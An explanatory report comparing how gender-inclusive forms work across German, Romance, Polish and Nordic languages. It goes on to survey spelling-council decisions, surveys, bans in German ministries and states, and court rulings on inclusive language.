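The German feminine plural usually adds "-innen" to the masculine stem, so a sign can mark the join and leave both parts readable. Müller-Spitzer and colleagues give this as one reason why signs work particularly well in the German plural. Italian nouns typically show gender in the final vowel, with "-o" or "-a" in the singular and "-i" or "-e" in the plural. There is no join to mark, so the asterisk replaces the ending, as in "lavorator*" (worker), and each word that agrees with the noun needs its own asterisk.

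The German advantage depends on using the plural. "Every student is tired" is "Jeder Student ist müde", and writers have to change both "jeder" and "Student" to make it inclusive. The words for "every" in French ("chaque"), Spanish ("cada") and Italian ("ogni") are the same for all genders. French and Italian writers therefore also change two words, the noun and the adjective, while Spanish writers change only the adjective. The usual German advice to prefer the plural does not always suit Spanish.

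*Enhancing Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation with Neomorphemes and Large Language Models* (Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues, 2024) provides a larger Italian sample of 841 sentences about people of unknown gender. The researchers marked every word whose form would reveal a person's gender. Of these 2,479 words, almost three per sentence, 940 were function words such as articles and prepositions. In the German press texts, by contrast, nouns made up 90 per cent of the words that would have to change. The Italian sentences come from a test for translation programs and mention people far more often than a newspaper does, so comparing the proportions of word types is fairer than comparing the totals.

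In the Italian sentence "Mi piace essere circondato dai miei amici" (I like being surrounded by my friends), four of the seven words show gender, and one of them, "circondato", shows the speaker's gender. German speakers can say "Ich bin gern von Freund*innen umgeben" without revealing their own gender.

### French

The median point, a dot at mid-height, separates the feminine ending from the rest of the word. It works easily in "étudiant·es" (students) because the feminine "étudiante" only adds "-e" to the masculine. Where the masculine and feminine differ more, the combined form is longer, so "danseurs" and "danseuses" (dancers) become "danseur·euses". Some writers put a second dot before the plural "s", as in "étudiant·e·s". Many French keyboards have no key for the dot, and some people type a hyphen, a full stop, brackets or a capital letter instead. Brackets have fallen out of favour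 because they make women look like an afterthought.

The dot is silent, so anyone reading "étudiant·es" aloud has to expand it to "étudiantes et étudiants" or invent a pronunciation. Gender agreement affects speech less than writing, because some forms that are spelled differently sound identical, such as "fatigués" and "fatiguées" or "ami" and "amie" (friend). Only two of the five words in the test sentence sound different when all the students are women. Some speakers fuse the two forms into one pronounceable word, such as "toustes" for "tous" and "toutes" or "lecteurices" for "lecteurs" and "lectrices" (readers).

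The paired form is much older and easier to say. Tibblin's *Les attitudes envers le langage inclusif* (2020) gives "Bonjour à toutes et à tous" as a typical example, with "Bonjour à tou-tes" as its short version. A French reply to a parliamentary question, published by the Assemblée nationale, encourages paired forms but not separators such as the median point. The public dispute over such spellings intensified in 2017, when the publisher Hatier released a schoolbook that used them.

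Paired forms have a problem in French that they don't have in German. In "Toutes les étudiantes et tous les étudiants sont fatigués", the adjective has to agree with both nouns, and the standard rule requires the masculine. The sentence therefore still contains a generic masculine, even though it names the women in full. Some reformers want the adjective to agree with the nearest noun instead, which would give "fatiguées" if the feminine noun came last.

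The French neopronoun "iel" (plural "iels", pronounced roughly "yel") blends "il" (he) and "elle" (she). Similarly, "celleux" blends the masculine and feminine words for "those", and "lea" blends the articles "le" and "la". *Man Made Language Models* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) counts "iel" and "celleux" as inclusive forms, alongside "il ou elle" and "danseur·euses".

The pronoun "iel" does not solve the problem of agreement, since "they are tired", said of one person, becomes "iel est fatigué·e". Translators can sometimes avoid this by their choice of verb. The French version of the video game *LongStory* translates "they just had to go" as "iel a juste dû partir", where no word has to agree with "iel". "Iel est parti·e" (they left) would have needed a dot. The example comes from *Gender in video games* (2024), which examines the French texts of games and finds that "iel", "iels" and "lea"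 are among the most frequent inclusive devices, ahead of rewording. Many of the games come from small independent developers in the LGBT community, so the result is evidence about that community and not about French in general.

French opinion on the median point depends on how pollsters ask about it. In *Écriture inclusive en France en 2021*, a survey of internet users by Mots Clés, a communications agency that promotes inclusive writing, 61 per cent of respondents judged the median point unfavourably, and 79 per cent judged words like "lecteurices" and "iels" unfavourably. But 65 per cent approved of feminine job titles, and 56 per cent approved of looking for neutral words.

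Support for the dot was higher in Ifop's *Les Français et l'écriture manuscrite* (2023), an online poll of 1,003 adults that was mainly about handwriting. Ifop found 48 per cent in favour of it in the media and 51 per cent in official documents, where 59 per cent of women but only 42 per cent of men supported it. Opinion may have softened in two years, but the wording of the question probably also raised support, because Ifop first explained that inclusive writing also covers feminine job titles and neutral terms, both of which respondents in 2021 had liked.

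Zuercher (2023) reports in the newspaper *Tribune de Genève* on a Swiss survey of 35,754 people, including 7,763 from the French-speaking part of the country. Only 9 per cent of French speakers said they write the median point. More chose paired forms, neutral wording or a footnote stating that the masculine includes women, and the generic masculine remained their first choice.

The same survey allows a comparison between languages, since Switzerland has speakers of three of them:

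| First language | Take care to use inclusive language | Always use the masculine for mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| German | 27% | 18% |
| French | 18% | 28% |
| Italian | 34% | 15% |

Italian speakers are the most willing to use inclusive language, even though agreement takes the most work in Italian, so that work does not determine willingness. However, the survey asked about inclusive language of every kind, and paired forms and neutral words need no asterisk. It also recorded what people think they do, and the linguist Louis de Saussure told Zuercher that their actual habits probably differ. The psycholinguist Pascal Gygax pointed to the opposite error, that the public equates inclusive writing with contracted forms like "étudiant·es", which are only a small part of it.

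### Spanish and Portuguese

Spanish writers who wanted a short form first used the at-sign, because "@" looks like an "a" inside an "o". "Tod@s" combines the feminine "todas" and the masculine "todos". "Todxs" replaces the vowel with an "x", and its users generally mean it to include non-binary people as well. Both forms are common in political writing, although the slash, as in "el/la candidato/a", is more widespread. Neither "@" nor "x" has a natural pronunciation in these endings, and people who read such texts aloud often say "e".

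The new ending "-e" makes that habit part of the spelling. "Todes" is easy to say and hear, so it is the only one of these forms that works equally well in speech and writing. The pronoun is "elle", pronounced roughly "EH-yeh". It is spelled like the French word for "she", which is awkward for anyone who reads both languages.

The neutral ending "-e" can be ambiguous in Spanish because many nouns for people already have a masculine plural in "-es". "Profesores" (teachers), for example, could be the ordinary masculine or the new neutral form. Only the article distinguishes the masculine "los profesores" from the neutral "les profesores". "Les" is already a pronoun, as in "les doy el libro" (I give them the book). Writers also have to change the spelling of some words to keep the consonant sound, so "amigos" (friends) becomes "amigues", with a silent "u".

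Spanish speakers have long used paired forms in speeches. Vicente Fox, president of Mexico from 2000 to 2006, was known for addressing "ciudadanos y ciudadanas" (citizens). Parodists respond by inventing feminine forms that don't exist, as in "hombres y hombras", from "hombre" (man). Paired forms cause the same agreement problem in Spanish as in French, and it is worse in speech because listeners can hear that the adjective is masculine, as in "todas las alumnas y todos los alumnos están cansados" (all the female and male students are tired).

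Portuguese has a similar system, with "todes" for "todos" and "todas". Because "ele" already means "he", the usual proposal for a neutral pronoun is "elu". Replacing the articles "o" and "a" with "e" would produce the word for "and", so some writers use "ê". Brazilians pronounce the final vowel of "todes" clearly, but in Portugal an unstressed "e" at the end of a word almost disappears, which makes the neutral ending hard to hear.

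### Italian

The asterisk is the simplest Italian device, as in "car* tutt*" (dear all). It replaces the final vowel, so a reader who says the word aloud is left with a bare consonant. Other proposals use "x", "@" or the letter "u", which can be pronounced, as in "unu scienziatu" (a scientist).

The best-known alternative is the schwa, "ə", a phonetic letter for the weak vowel at the start of the English word "about". This vowel occurs in Neapolitan and other southern dialects but not in standard Italian. Some users write "ə" for one person and another phonetic letter, "ɜ", for several, as in "unə scienziatə" (a scientist) and "alcunɜ scienziatɜ" (a few scientists). Others write "ə" for both. Neither letter is on an ordinary keyboard, and most Italians would struggle to tell the two vowels apart by ear because they sound so similar.

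The pronunciation of the Italian "amicɜ" (friends) is also unclear, because the "c" sounds like English "ch" in the masculine "amici" and like "k" in the feminine "amiche".

Even the articles have no agreed gender-neutral form in Italian. The ordinary ones ("il" and "lo" are masculine, "la" is feminine) have too little in common for a new ending to simply replace the old one, and advocates have proposed both "lɜ" and "ɜ" for the plural. When Piergentili and colleagues prepared their test sentences, they could write most nouns and adjectives as a stem plus a gap, but they had to leave a blank for each whole article and preposition, to be filled in according to whichever system a user prefers.

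Someone who writes in schwa also has to find every word that needs one. In *GFG*, a set of tests for gender-fair Italian, Frenda, Piergentili and colleagues (2024) translate "I am glad to know such knowledgeable doctors" in two ways. The schwa version uses "medicə" and "preparatə" for the doctors but the masculine "contento" (glad) for the speaker. The neutral version uses "felice" (happy), which is the same for everyone. If specialists can overlook a masculine adjective in a seven-word sentence, other writers will do it often.

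Piergentili and colleagues write that people use forms like these mostly within LGBT communities and in informal settings, though use and acceptance are growing. People in those communities also have a reason to prefer them to neutral wording, because someone who asks for "ə" is stating a gender identity, which a sentence that avoids gender leaves out. Since people use the schwa mostly in these settings, it is unlikely to explain the 34 per cent of Italian speakers in the Swiss survey, who more probably had paired forms and neutral words in mind.

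### Neutral rewording with agreement

German writers can replace "die Teilnehmer" (the participants) with "die Teilnehmenden", a plural participle that shows no gender. The Italian noun "partecipanti" is also the same for everyone, but Di Natale and colleagues point out that its article is not, so the writer has to choose between "i partecipanti" and "le partecipanti". Spanish likewise has "los participantes" and "las participantes". In French the participle itself changes ("participants", "participantes"), so a noun like "élèves" (pupils) works better, because "les élèves" shows no gender until an adjective follows.

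Romance languages have two kinds of epicene noun. Nouns like the Spanish "estudiante" (student) have one form, but their articles and adjectives match the person's gender, as in "el estudiante cansado" and "la estudiante cansada". Nouns like the Spanish "persona" or the Italian "vittima" (victim) have a fixed gender. "Una persona cansada" can be a man, because "cansada" agrees with "persona". Of the two kinds, only nouns with a fixed gender let the writer use articles and adjectives without indicating the person's gender.

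Spanish writers seem to use few epicene nouns, which have a fixed gender. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (2024) reports a count of the words for people that a language model picked out in several collections of Spanish text. Epicene nouns such as "persona", "miembro" (member) and "víctima" made up 5.8 per cent of them, or 350 words, of which 183 were "persona" or "personas". In the German press texts, epicene nouns made up 27 per cent of all nouns for people. The texts and methods differ, so the gap may be smaller than this, but it is too wide for differences in counting to explain fully. Twice in the Spanish texts "miembro", normally masculine, appeared with the feminine article "la", which shows that writers can override even a fixed gender when they have a woman in mind.

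Collective nouns also have a gender of their own. They include the French "lectorat" (readership), the Italian "corpo docente" (teaching staff) and "cittadinanza" (citizenry), and the Spanish "alumnado" (student body). Doyen and Todirascu (2025), in *GeNRe*, turn "Les lecteurs assidus financent le journal" (avid readers fund the paper) into "Le lectorat assidu finance le journal". The new subject is singular, so the article, adjective and verb change too. The researchers chose this method partly because French speakers find it less contentious than signs, as it needs no unusual spelling or punctuation. However, it works only for groups, and it can make the meaning less exact, since a readership is not quite the same as some readers.

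These words are neutral in meaning but still take masculine or feminine agreement. "Todo el alumnado está cansado" includes every student, yet "todo", "el" and "cansado" are all masculine. Phrases built on the word for "person" are feminine instead. In French, a teacher of any gender can be "une personne professeure", in which all three words are feminine. Experiments are needed to show whether readers take such agreement as a sign of the person's gender.

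Long paraphrases weaken the style. For the sentence about being surrounded by friends, Piergentili and colleagues offer "Mi piace avere persone amiche intorno a me", which is only one word longer than the original. A more explicit version, which refers to people "whom I consider my friends", has thirteen words instead of seven. The researchers think such wording is acceptable only in formal and institutional texts.

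Neutral wording is most useful in administrative Italian, where it can often replace gendered expressions. Frenda and colleagues had five trained annotators read 35 documents from the University of Brescia, split into about 2,200 short texts. The annotators marked 4,311 gendered expressions in 1,215 of the texts. Nearly all were masculine forms used for mixed groups or unknown people, such as "gli iscritti" (those enrolled), which can become "le persone iscritte". Only 31 were masculine titles for a particular woman, like "il professore ordinario Maria Rossi". The annotators found neutral wording for at least one of the expressions in 1,120 of the 1,215 texts.

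### Polish

Polish has three genders, like German, but using the plural does not avoid gender marking. It has one set of plural forms for groups that include at least one man and another for everyone and everything else. "Wszyscy studenci są zmęczeni" (all the students are tired) becomes "Wszystkie studentki są zmęczone" if they are all women, and three of the four words change. In the past tense the verb also changes, from "byli" to "były", so all four words change.

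Wróblewska and Żuk (2025), in *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, use a Polish short form with a star, but it works differently from the German one. In "pracowni*ków/czek" (employees), which abbreviates "pracowników" and "pracowniczek", the star follows the shared stem, and a slash separates the masculine ending from the feminine. Because both endings are written in full, the Polish form avoids the problem with the German "Ärzt*in", which contains no correct masculine. The text is denser, however. One of their examples, about the jury of a piano competition, has "8 Pol*aków/ek, pianist*ów/ek i pedago*gów/żek" (eight Poles, pianists and teachers). In the next sentence the verb is also split, as "mi*eli/ały" (had).

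Polish numerals also come into it. A mixed group of five takes a special collective number, so "five candidates" is "pięcioro kandydat*ów/ek".

Nobody can say these words as written, so anyone reading aloud has to expand each one into a pair. For this reason, Wróblewska and Żuk told their annotators to avoid the star in transcripts of speech and write "pacjenci i pacjentki" (male and female patients) or something similar. For neutral wording, Polish relies on "osoba" (person), as in "osoby uczestniczące w spotkaniu" (people taking part in the meeting). Because the word is grammatically feminine, Wróblewska and Żuk avoid calling such language gender-neutral. Readers accept some uses of it, such as "osoba studencka" (a student person), less readily than paired forms.

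Their project is one of the few to measure how much text has to change in a language where many words must agree in gender. Trained linguists rewrote almost 30,000 passages, about 2.1 million words and other text units, in inclusive Polish. They changed around 2 per cent of the units, about twice the German share of 0.95 per cent. The share was 1.8 per cent in a balanced sample of general Polish texts and 3 per cent in laws and administrative documents, although only a quarter of the legal and administrative passages needed any change. The higher share in these documents fits the expectation that rules and regulations contain far more generic masculines than news does.

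| Form chosen by the Polish annotators | Approximate share of changes |
|---|---|
| Two nouns joined by "and" or "or" | 38% |
| Star | 25% |
| Neutral wording or a feminine form alone | 22% |
| Slash | 15% |

Linguists made these choices under guidelines that allowed the star as the only abbreviation, so the choices don't show what Poles in general write. The star also covers only women and men. The notation could include a third ending, as in "urzędni*k/czka/cze" (official), but Wróblewska and Żuk left it out because non-binary forms are not yet standardised in Polish.

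### Swedish, Dutch and Icelandic

Swedish speakers hardly need special gender-inclusive forms, because most Swedish nouns for people have a single form and adjectives change with number but not with a person's sex. "Alla studenter är trötta" ("All students are tired") would be the same if all the students were women. The main gap was a gender-neutral pronoun for one person, since Swedish had only "han" (he) and "hon" (she).

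"Hen" fills that gap with one new word. Writers had proposed it as early as the 1960s, perhaps with the Finnish "hän" in mind, which means both "he" and "she". It became the subject of national debate in 2012, after a children's picture book used it for its main character, and the Swedish Academy included it in its 2015 dictionary. People use "hen" both for someone whose gender is unknown and for someone non-binary. Its possessive, "hens", is easy to form, and the word is as simple to say as "han" (he) and "hon" (she). A Swedish speaker who has learned "hen" has learned nearly the whole system, whereas a German speaker who uses a comparable pronoun such as "xier" must still decide on the form of every noun and article.

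Dutch is similar, though some Dutch nouns for people do have feminine forms. According to *Transforming Dutch* (2024), Dutch verbs do not agree in gender, and some job titles already have neutral alternatives. In 2016, 500 members of the community took part in a vote on pronouns held by Transgender Netwerk Nederland. Rather than a newly coined pronoun, non-binary people increasingly use "hen", which otherwise means "them", and "die", which otherwise means "that" or "who". The two are interchangeable and, unlike the English "they", take a singular verb, so "hen is moe" (they are tired) can only refer to one person.

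Icelandic speakers, whose language has kept three genders and full agreement, went the opposite way and replaced feminine job titles with masculine ones meant for everybody. A nurse used to be called a "hjúkrunarkona" (literally "nursing woman") and is now called a "hjúkrunarfræðingur" ("nursing specialist"), a word that is grammatically masculine whatever the nurse's gender.

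## Spelling authorities, laws and bans

German spelling rules are legally binding only in schools and in public administration, including the courts. In 1998, the Federal Constitutional Court allowed a disputed spelling reform to go ahead and noted that people outside those institutions could go on spelling as they pleased. A newspaper or a company can therefore legally print "Lehrer*innen".

### The spelling council

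The Council for German Orthography observes how people write and proposes changes to the official spelling rules. These changes bind schools and authorities only once the responsible governments approve them. Germany, Austria, Switzerland, Liechtenstein, South Tyrol and the German-speaking part of Belgium have supported the council since 2004, and Luxembourg has an advisory vote.

The Council for German Orthography (Rat für deutsche Rechtschreibung) has barely changed its position on inclusive writing since November 2018, when it first adopted criteria for inclusive texts. In March 2021 it confirmed them and advised against adding the star, the underscore and the colon to the rulebook. In December 2023 it published the criteria again (Rat für deutsche Rechtschreibung, 2023). It affirmed that everyone deserves gender-fair language, but called this a task for society and politics that spelling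 rules cannot solve.

The council wants inclusive texts to be factually correct, understandable and easy to read aloud, partly for the sake of blind people and an ageing population. They should let readers concentrate on the essential information and should not make written German harder to learn. Official and legal texts also have to be unambiguous. The council also wants software to be able to translate the texts as automatically as possible, which matters in places such as South Tyrol and Switzerland, where authorities publish the same text in German and in Italian or French.

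Paired forms and neutral rewording satisfy most of these criteria, and the rulebook already covers the slash with a hyphen, as in "Bürger/-innen". The signs meant for all genders were more difficult, and the council agreed on a passage about them in Eupen, Belgium, in July 2023. *Beschluss des Rats für deutsche Rechtschreibung vom 14.07.2023* (2023) describes how people use the star, the underscore and the colon inside words and places these signs outside the core of German spelling.

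The council reasons that a special character such as "§" has a fixed place, in front of the number of a legal paragraph, and leaves the words around it unchanged, while a star inside a word changes the word's spelling. Brackets, hyphens and apostrophes can do that too, and the rulebook has rules for them. But the star also expresses something about gender identity, which the council calls a "metalinguistic" meaning, and it causes unresolved grammatical problems. The council's example is "der*die Präsident*in", where the writer has to double the article as well.

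The passage became part of the new rulebook, which has been binding since 1 July 2024. Two days later the Rat für deutsche Rechtschreibung (2024) explained that it could not adopt the signs because they had no clear scientific justification at present, but that it could not ignore their use either. The lack of a scientific justification is a weak reason, since few spelling conventions have one. In the same revision the council dropped "Spagetti" and "Tunfisch" because hardly anyone wrote them, and admitted "gefakt" and "gefaked" (faked) because people used them. By that standard, the better argument against the star is that it is rare. Nouns with signs for all genders made up only 0.7 per cent of the nouns that Ochs and Rüdiger counted in the press.

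The status of a word written with a gender star is unclear because the sign appears in the rulebook without any rule for its use. The council let the education authorities decide whether a pupil who writes "Schüler*innen" has made a mistake. It mentioned "receptive tolerance" as one possible policy, which would presumably mean that teachers accept the signs without teaching them. The council thought that younger pupils should concentrate on learning the regular system and that older ones can discuss the signs in class. It also noted that universities increasingly depart from official spelling, that their right to do so is disputed, and that they train the teachers who must later teach the official rules.

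### Laws that require inclusive wording

German law required some inclusive wording long before it restricted any. Under section 4(3) of the Federal Equality Act, federal regulations, contracts, forms and official letters "should" express the equality of women and men in their language. In German administrative law, "should" normally means "must" unless there is a special reason for an exception. A similar clause applies to the armed forces. Both clauses mention only women and men, so "Bürgerinnen und Bürger" satisfies them.

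Federal authorities therefore have to write inclusively and to follow official spelling, which does not include the star. In *Verwendung von geschlechtsinklusiver Sprache in Bundesbehörden*, its March 2026 answer to a parliamentary question from the far-right party AfD, the Bundesregierung (2026) listed the rules that its ministries and agencies had in force on 10 February. For internal communication, five of the 19 highest authorities reported that inclusive language was mandatory, three recommended it, five had no rule and the Agriculture Ministry prohibited it. The other five referred to the Equality Act or to the spelling rules.

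These labels are misleading because the authorities understood "inclusive language" differently. The Agriculture Ministry explained in a footnote that its ban covers only signs and contracted forms, and that inclusive wording remains allowed. The Economy Ministry reported a mandatory rule but cited the spelling rulebook. Several authorities cited the same Family Ministry circular from September 2021, some as the basis for a duty and others as the basis for a prohibition. Both readings are possible because an authority can require paired forms and forbid stars at the same time. Among the bodies listed, only the Federal Police reported both a duty and a prohibition.

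| Authority | Rule reported to parliament | Date of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Health Ministry | Inclusive language mandatory | October 2018 |
| Finance Ministry | Staff "should" use inclusive language | February 2024 |
| Federal Police | Equal naming of women and men mandatory; star, underscore and colon prohibited | June 2025 |
| Agriculture Ministry | Star, colon, underscore, slash and capital I prohibited; inclusive wording allowed | September 2025 |
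| Agency for the protection of young people in the media | In external texts, neutral words or paired forms; signs allowed in quotations if the person quoted wants them | November 2025 |

The Agriculture Ministry's ban is stricter than the spelling council's rules, which accept "Bürger/-innen". By contrast, the Federal Office for Family Affairs allows the gender star in public communication where its work calls for it.

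### Bans in the German states

The states run the schools, and several acted before the federal ministries. Saxony and Schleswig-Holstein told their schools in 2021 to keep to the official rules, so teachers there treat the star as a mistake. Saxony-Anhalt followed in 2023. Since 1 April 2024, Bavaria's general rules for public authorities have banned gender-inclusive signs inside words, and the ban also applies to schools and universities. The Bavarian cabinet specified that the ban would stand whatever the spelling council decided in future, which made it a political decision and not just a spelling rule. Hesse banned the signs in its state administration the same year.

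None of these states prohibits inclusive wording as such. A Bavarian school can write to "Schülerinnen und Schüler" or to "Lehrkräfte", and German states have long had their own laws or decrees calling for the equal treatment of women and men in official language. The word "Genderverbot" (gender ban), which both sides use, is therefore misleading.

### The Foreign Ministry and the search for stars

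Annalena Baerbock, the Green foreign minister until 2025, introduced the gender star at her ministry. Her successor, the Christian Democrat Johann Wadephul, ended its use. *Germany bans gender-neutral language in foreign ministry* (2026), on the news site bdnews24, dates the decision to 2025, but the Catholic news site kath.net reported it only in July 2026, in *Deutsches Auswärtiges Amt verzichtet auf Genderschreibweise* (2026).

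In late November 2026 the news magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that the ministry was using artificial intelligence to find and remove the remaining stars in documents and on web pages. Officials who kept writing them reportedly received complaints by phone. The British newspaper *The Telegraph* also covered the story, citing insiders who thought that Wadephul had become fixated on the issue. According to the same reports, Wadephul's reason was that officials should concentrate on conflicts such as those in Ukraine and Iran. *Grünen-Politikerin kritisiert Wadephuls Gender-Verbot* (2026) reports that Agnieszka Brugger, a deputy leader of the Greens in parliament, used this argument against him, criticizing the effort that the ministry was putting into enforcement.

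An ordinary text search can find every asterisk between two letters. But deleting the asterisks from "der*die Präsident*in" does not leave correct German, so the phrase has to be rewritten, and software that can analyze the sentence is more useful for that.

Officials can still write "Bürgerinnen und Bürger", and under the Equality Act they normally should, so the English headline about a ban on "gender-neutral language" misstates the ban's scope. The ministry had told parliament in the spring that its letters should express the equality of women and men while following the spelling rules.

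The difference between paired forms and gender stars mattered in a dispute that became public in October 2026. The Czech news site Novinky reported in *Šéfky oddělení na německém ministerstvu sabotují spisy* (2026) that two heads of section at the ministry were holding up documents that did not name people in both the masculine and the feminine. If that description is accurate, the two women were insisting on paired forms, which the law favours and the ban does not cover. Insisting on stars would have meant defying the minister. Accounts of the affair tend not to distinguish between the two demands.

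Wadephul then extended the rule to the Goethe-Institut, which teaches German and promotes German culture around the world with ministry funding. A framework contract that took effect on 20 November 2026 requires the institute to use official German spelling in its official communication, according to *Schluß mit Gendersternchen* (2026), an approving article in the far-right magazine *ZUERST!*. Because the requirement concerns spelling, it rules out the star but not neutral or paired forms.

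*Der Spiegel* also asked the other ministries about their practice. *Ministerien handhaben Gendersprache sehr unterschiedlich* (2026), an agency report from early December, reports from the answers that ministries differ widely and that only the Foreign Ministry strictly monitors a ban. Wadephul's ministry stands out for its enforcement, since the Agriculture Ministry had banned more kinds of short form a year earlier without such publicity.

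Wolfram Weimer, the federal commissioner for culture, had started a similar argument in the summer of 2025. He banned the signs in his office's official communication and recommended that publicly funded museums, foundations and broadcasters do the same. He described language as "not a playground for ideologues", as translated in the art magazine Finestre sull'Arte's article *Germany, culture minister bans plurals with asterisks*. The writers' association PEN Berlin replied with a sarcastic press release, *Well done, Mr. Minister! But gender-inclusive language alone is not enough* (2025). Weimer's recommendation did not legally bind the museums and broadcasters, whereas the Goethe-Institut has signed a contract.

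### What the courts have decided

German courts have mostly avoided deciding whether anyone must or must not write inclusively. The best-known recent case concerned a chemist at the Federal Maritime and Hydrographic Agency in Hamburg, who was also its radiation protection officer. Her manager told her to revise the agency's radiation protection instruction to use inclusive language and include a particular clarification. She did not make the changes, and the agency gave her two written warnings and then dismissed her.

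The Hamburg labour court found the warnings and the dismissal invalid, and on 5 February 2026 the regional labour court rejected the agency's appeals. According to lawyers at Ogletree Deakins, the judges found that revising the instruction was not part of the employee's job, either under her contract or through a valid delegation under the Radiation Protection Act, so she could refuse to make any changes to it. The judges did not address whether an employer may order someone to use inclusive language.

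Both sides have made exaggerated claims about the case. Opponents of inclusive language have called it a victory over compulsory gendering, an issue the court did not consider. The government told parliament that the agency had lost for "purely formal reasons" and that language was only indirectly involved. But the lack of any duty to do the work is a substantive reason, and the manager had ordered inclusive wording as part of that work. The AfD's question also attributed to the agency a claim that inclusive language was a "moral obligation", a phrase that, according to the government, came from a dispute at a different employer.

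It remains open whether a similar order would be valid if the text were part of the employee's job. The government wrote that no statute or collective agreement in the federal administration contains a language requirement whose breach would violate an employee's duties. But it also wrote that each ministry sets and enforces its own standards, and it lists inclusive language as mandatory at the Hamburg agency since August 2024. An employer who relied on such a rule in a future case would have a better chance than this one did.

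German courts have rejected individuals' attempts both to require inclusive language and to stop it. Marlies Krämer, a savings bank customer, sued because the bank's forms called her "Kunde" and "Kontoinhaber" (customer and account holder, both masculine). In March 2018 the Federal Court of Justice ruled against her because in ordinary usage such masculine nouns can include people of any sex. In 2022 a court in Ingolstadt dismissed a Volkswagen employee's suit against a guideline at Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi that recommended the underscore, because the guideline did not bind him. In 2023 the Berlin administrative court refused a father's urgent application to stop schools from using such signs.

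Courts have given people more protection when the wording refers to one identifiable person. In 2022 the higher regional court in Frankfurt ordered the railway company Deutsche Bahn to let a non-binary customer book tickets without choosing between "Herr" and "Frau" (Mr and Ms), and awarded the customer 1,000 euros in compensation. Individuals in Germany therefore have some right to be addressed correctly, but no court has recognised a right to a particular plural form.

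### Austria and Switzerland

Austria applies the same spelling rules as Germany in its schools and authorities. Its constitution also allows official titles to take a form that shows the officeholder's sex. In 2023, the state of Lower Austria instructed its officials to follow the spelling council and stop using the star and the capital I.

The Swiss Languages Act of 2007 obliges federal authorities to pay attention to gender-fair wording. In June 2021 the Federal Chancellery, which is responsible for the language of official texts, ruled out the star, the colon and the underscore in German and recommended paired forms, neutral nouns and rephrasing. Zurich's city government, however, allowed its staff to use the star. Opponents collected signatures for an initiative to ban it, which the city's voters rejected in November 2024. This was one of the few popular votes held on a gender sign.

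### The Romance-speaking countries

Governments in France, Spain, Italy, Argentina and Brazil differ on feminine nouns, but those that have legislated against particular forms have mostly targeted signs inside words and new endings, as in Germany.

France's main rule is a circular that Prime Minister Édouard Philippe issued in November 2017. It tells ministries to keep inclusive writing out of texts for the official gazette, where the masculine serves as the neutral form. It also requires feminine titles for women in office and asks for both forms in recruitment notices, as in "le candidat ou la candidate". In May 2021 the education minister, Jean-Michel Blanquer, took a similar approach in schools, excluding the median point and encouraging feminine job titles. The Senate voted in October 2023 for a much broader ban that would also cover contracts and instruction manuals, but it cannot become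 law on the Senate's vote alone.

Spain's Equality Act of 2007 requires public authorities to pursue non-sexist language in the administration as a general aim, but the Royal Spanish Academy disagrees with much of the practice. When the government asked the academy to examine the wording of the constitution, it replied in January 2020 that the document's masculine nouns already include women. The academy strongly influences dictionaries and style, but its opinions do not bind public authorities, unlike the German council's rulebook, which binds them once governments have approved it.

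The Accademia della Crusca, Italy's language academy, advised the Court of Cassation in 2023 against using the schwa and the asterisk in legal documents, but supported feminine titles for women. In March 2025 the education ministry relied on the academy's view when it told schools to avoid both signs in official communications.

Argentina's ban is broader. In February 2024 President Javier Milei's spokesman announced that the national administration would no longer use "e", "x" or "@" as neutral endings, and would avoid what he called the unnecessary inclusion of the feminine. Avoiding the feminine in this way would conflict with the Equality Act if a German ministry did it. The city of Buenos Aires had already banned the neutral endings in its schools in 2022.

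In Brazil, several states and cities passed bans on neutral language. In February 2023 the Supreme Court struck down a Rondônia state law that prohibited it in schools, because only the federal parliament may legislate on the foundations of education. The court did not decide whether such a ban is otherwise constitutional. A federal law of November 2025 on plain language in public administration bars official texts from using new gender endings that depart from established grammar and spelling.

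### The arguments over rules

Readability is the most common reason for a ban. The spelling council holds that signs inside words make texts harder to understand, read aloud and translate automatically. Supporters of the signs reply that a ban is unnecessary if readers cope well, which experiments can test. The council's argument also applies to the slash, which the rulebook covers, because "der/die Bürger/-in" is at least as hard to read aloud as "der*die Bürger*in". The council can answer that a slash merely abbreviates two ordinary words, but that point about meaning doesn't make the text easier to read. The claim about automatic translation will become outdated fastest, because it depends on what current software can do.

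The concern about learning to write is stronger. Children in German schools already struggle with spelling, as the council points out, and a sign is hard to teach when adults have not agreed on its grammar. This is a reason to keep the signs out of primary school textbooks, but it has little bearing on a ministry's letters to adults.

Supporters of bans also appeal to legal certainty. A law must make clear to whom it applies, and the council fears that signs without an agreed meaning would leave doubt. For example, a "Mieter" (tenant) in a statute may be a limited company, whereas "Mieter*in" is meant to refer to people of all gender identities, and a company has none. But "Mieterin oder Mieter" has the same problem, and German legislators regularly use paired forms. A definition at the start of the law would remove the doubt for both forms.

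In 2020, Germany's Justice Ministry drafted an insolvency law that used feminine nouns generically throughout. The Interior Ministry objected that the law might then apply only to women, and the government changed the nouns to the masculine. Defenders of the generic masculine see this as confirmation that only the masculine has an established general meaning. Critics can fairly ask why a court should be trusted to read "Schuldner" (debtor) as including women but not the feminine "Schuldnerin" as including men.

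The main argument for the signs is that they recognise non-binary people. In 2017 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the general right of personality protects the gender identity of people who are neither male nor female, and that the civil register had to offer them a positive entry or stop recording gender altogether. Supporters of the signs conclude that the state cannot recognise a third category in its register and then address the public only as women and men. The legal assessment *Rechtliche Einschätzung staatlicher „Genderverbote“* (2024) considers banning the signs in authorities, schools, universities or public broadcasting problematic under anti-discrimination law, because the constitution obliges the state to exercise its powers without discrimination.

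Defenders of the bans reply that neutral wording recognises everyone without any sign, since "Studierende" includes a non-binary student as much as "Student*innen" does. This is a good answer where a neutral word exists, but in practice many officials who drop the star will write "Studentinnen und Studenten", which leaves out non-binary students. A ministry that wanted to ban the signs without excluding anyone could require neutral wording and allow paired forms only as a last resort, but the federal rules treat the two as equally good.

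*Verfassungswidrige Anweisung zur Diskriminierung* (Lembke, 2026) goes further than the 2024 assessment. Lembke wrote this legal opinion for the federal association of university equality officers, which opposes the bans. She argues that bans at universities are unconstitutional, that the generic masculine fails to address women, and that the duty to treat women and men equally in official language remains binding even though authorities have ignored it for decades. She also derives a duty to address people correctly from the right of personality. This last argument has the most support in case law, but it falls well short of establishing a right to the gender star in general texts. The Federal Court of Justice rejected even Krämer's narrower claim to a feminine noun in a form addressed to her.

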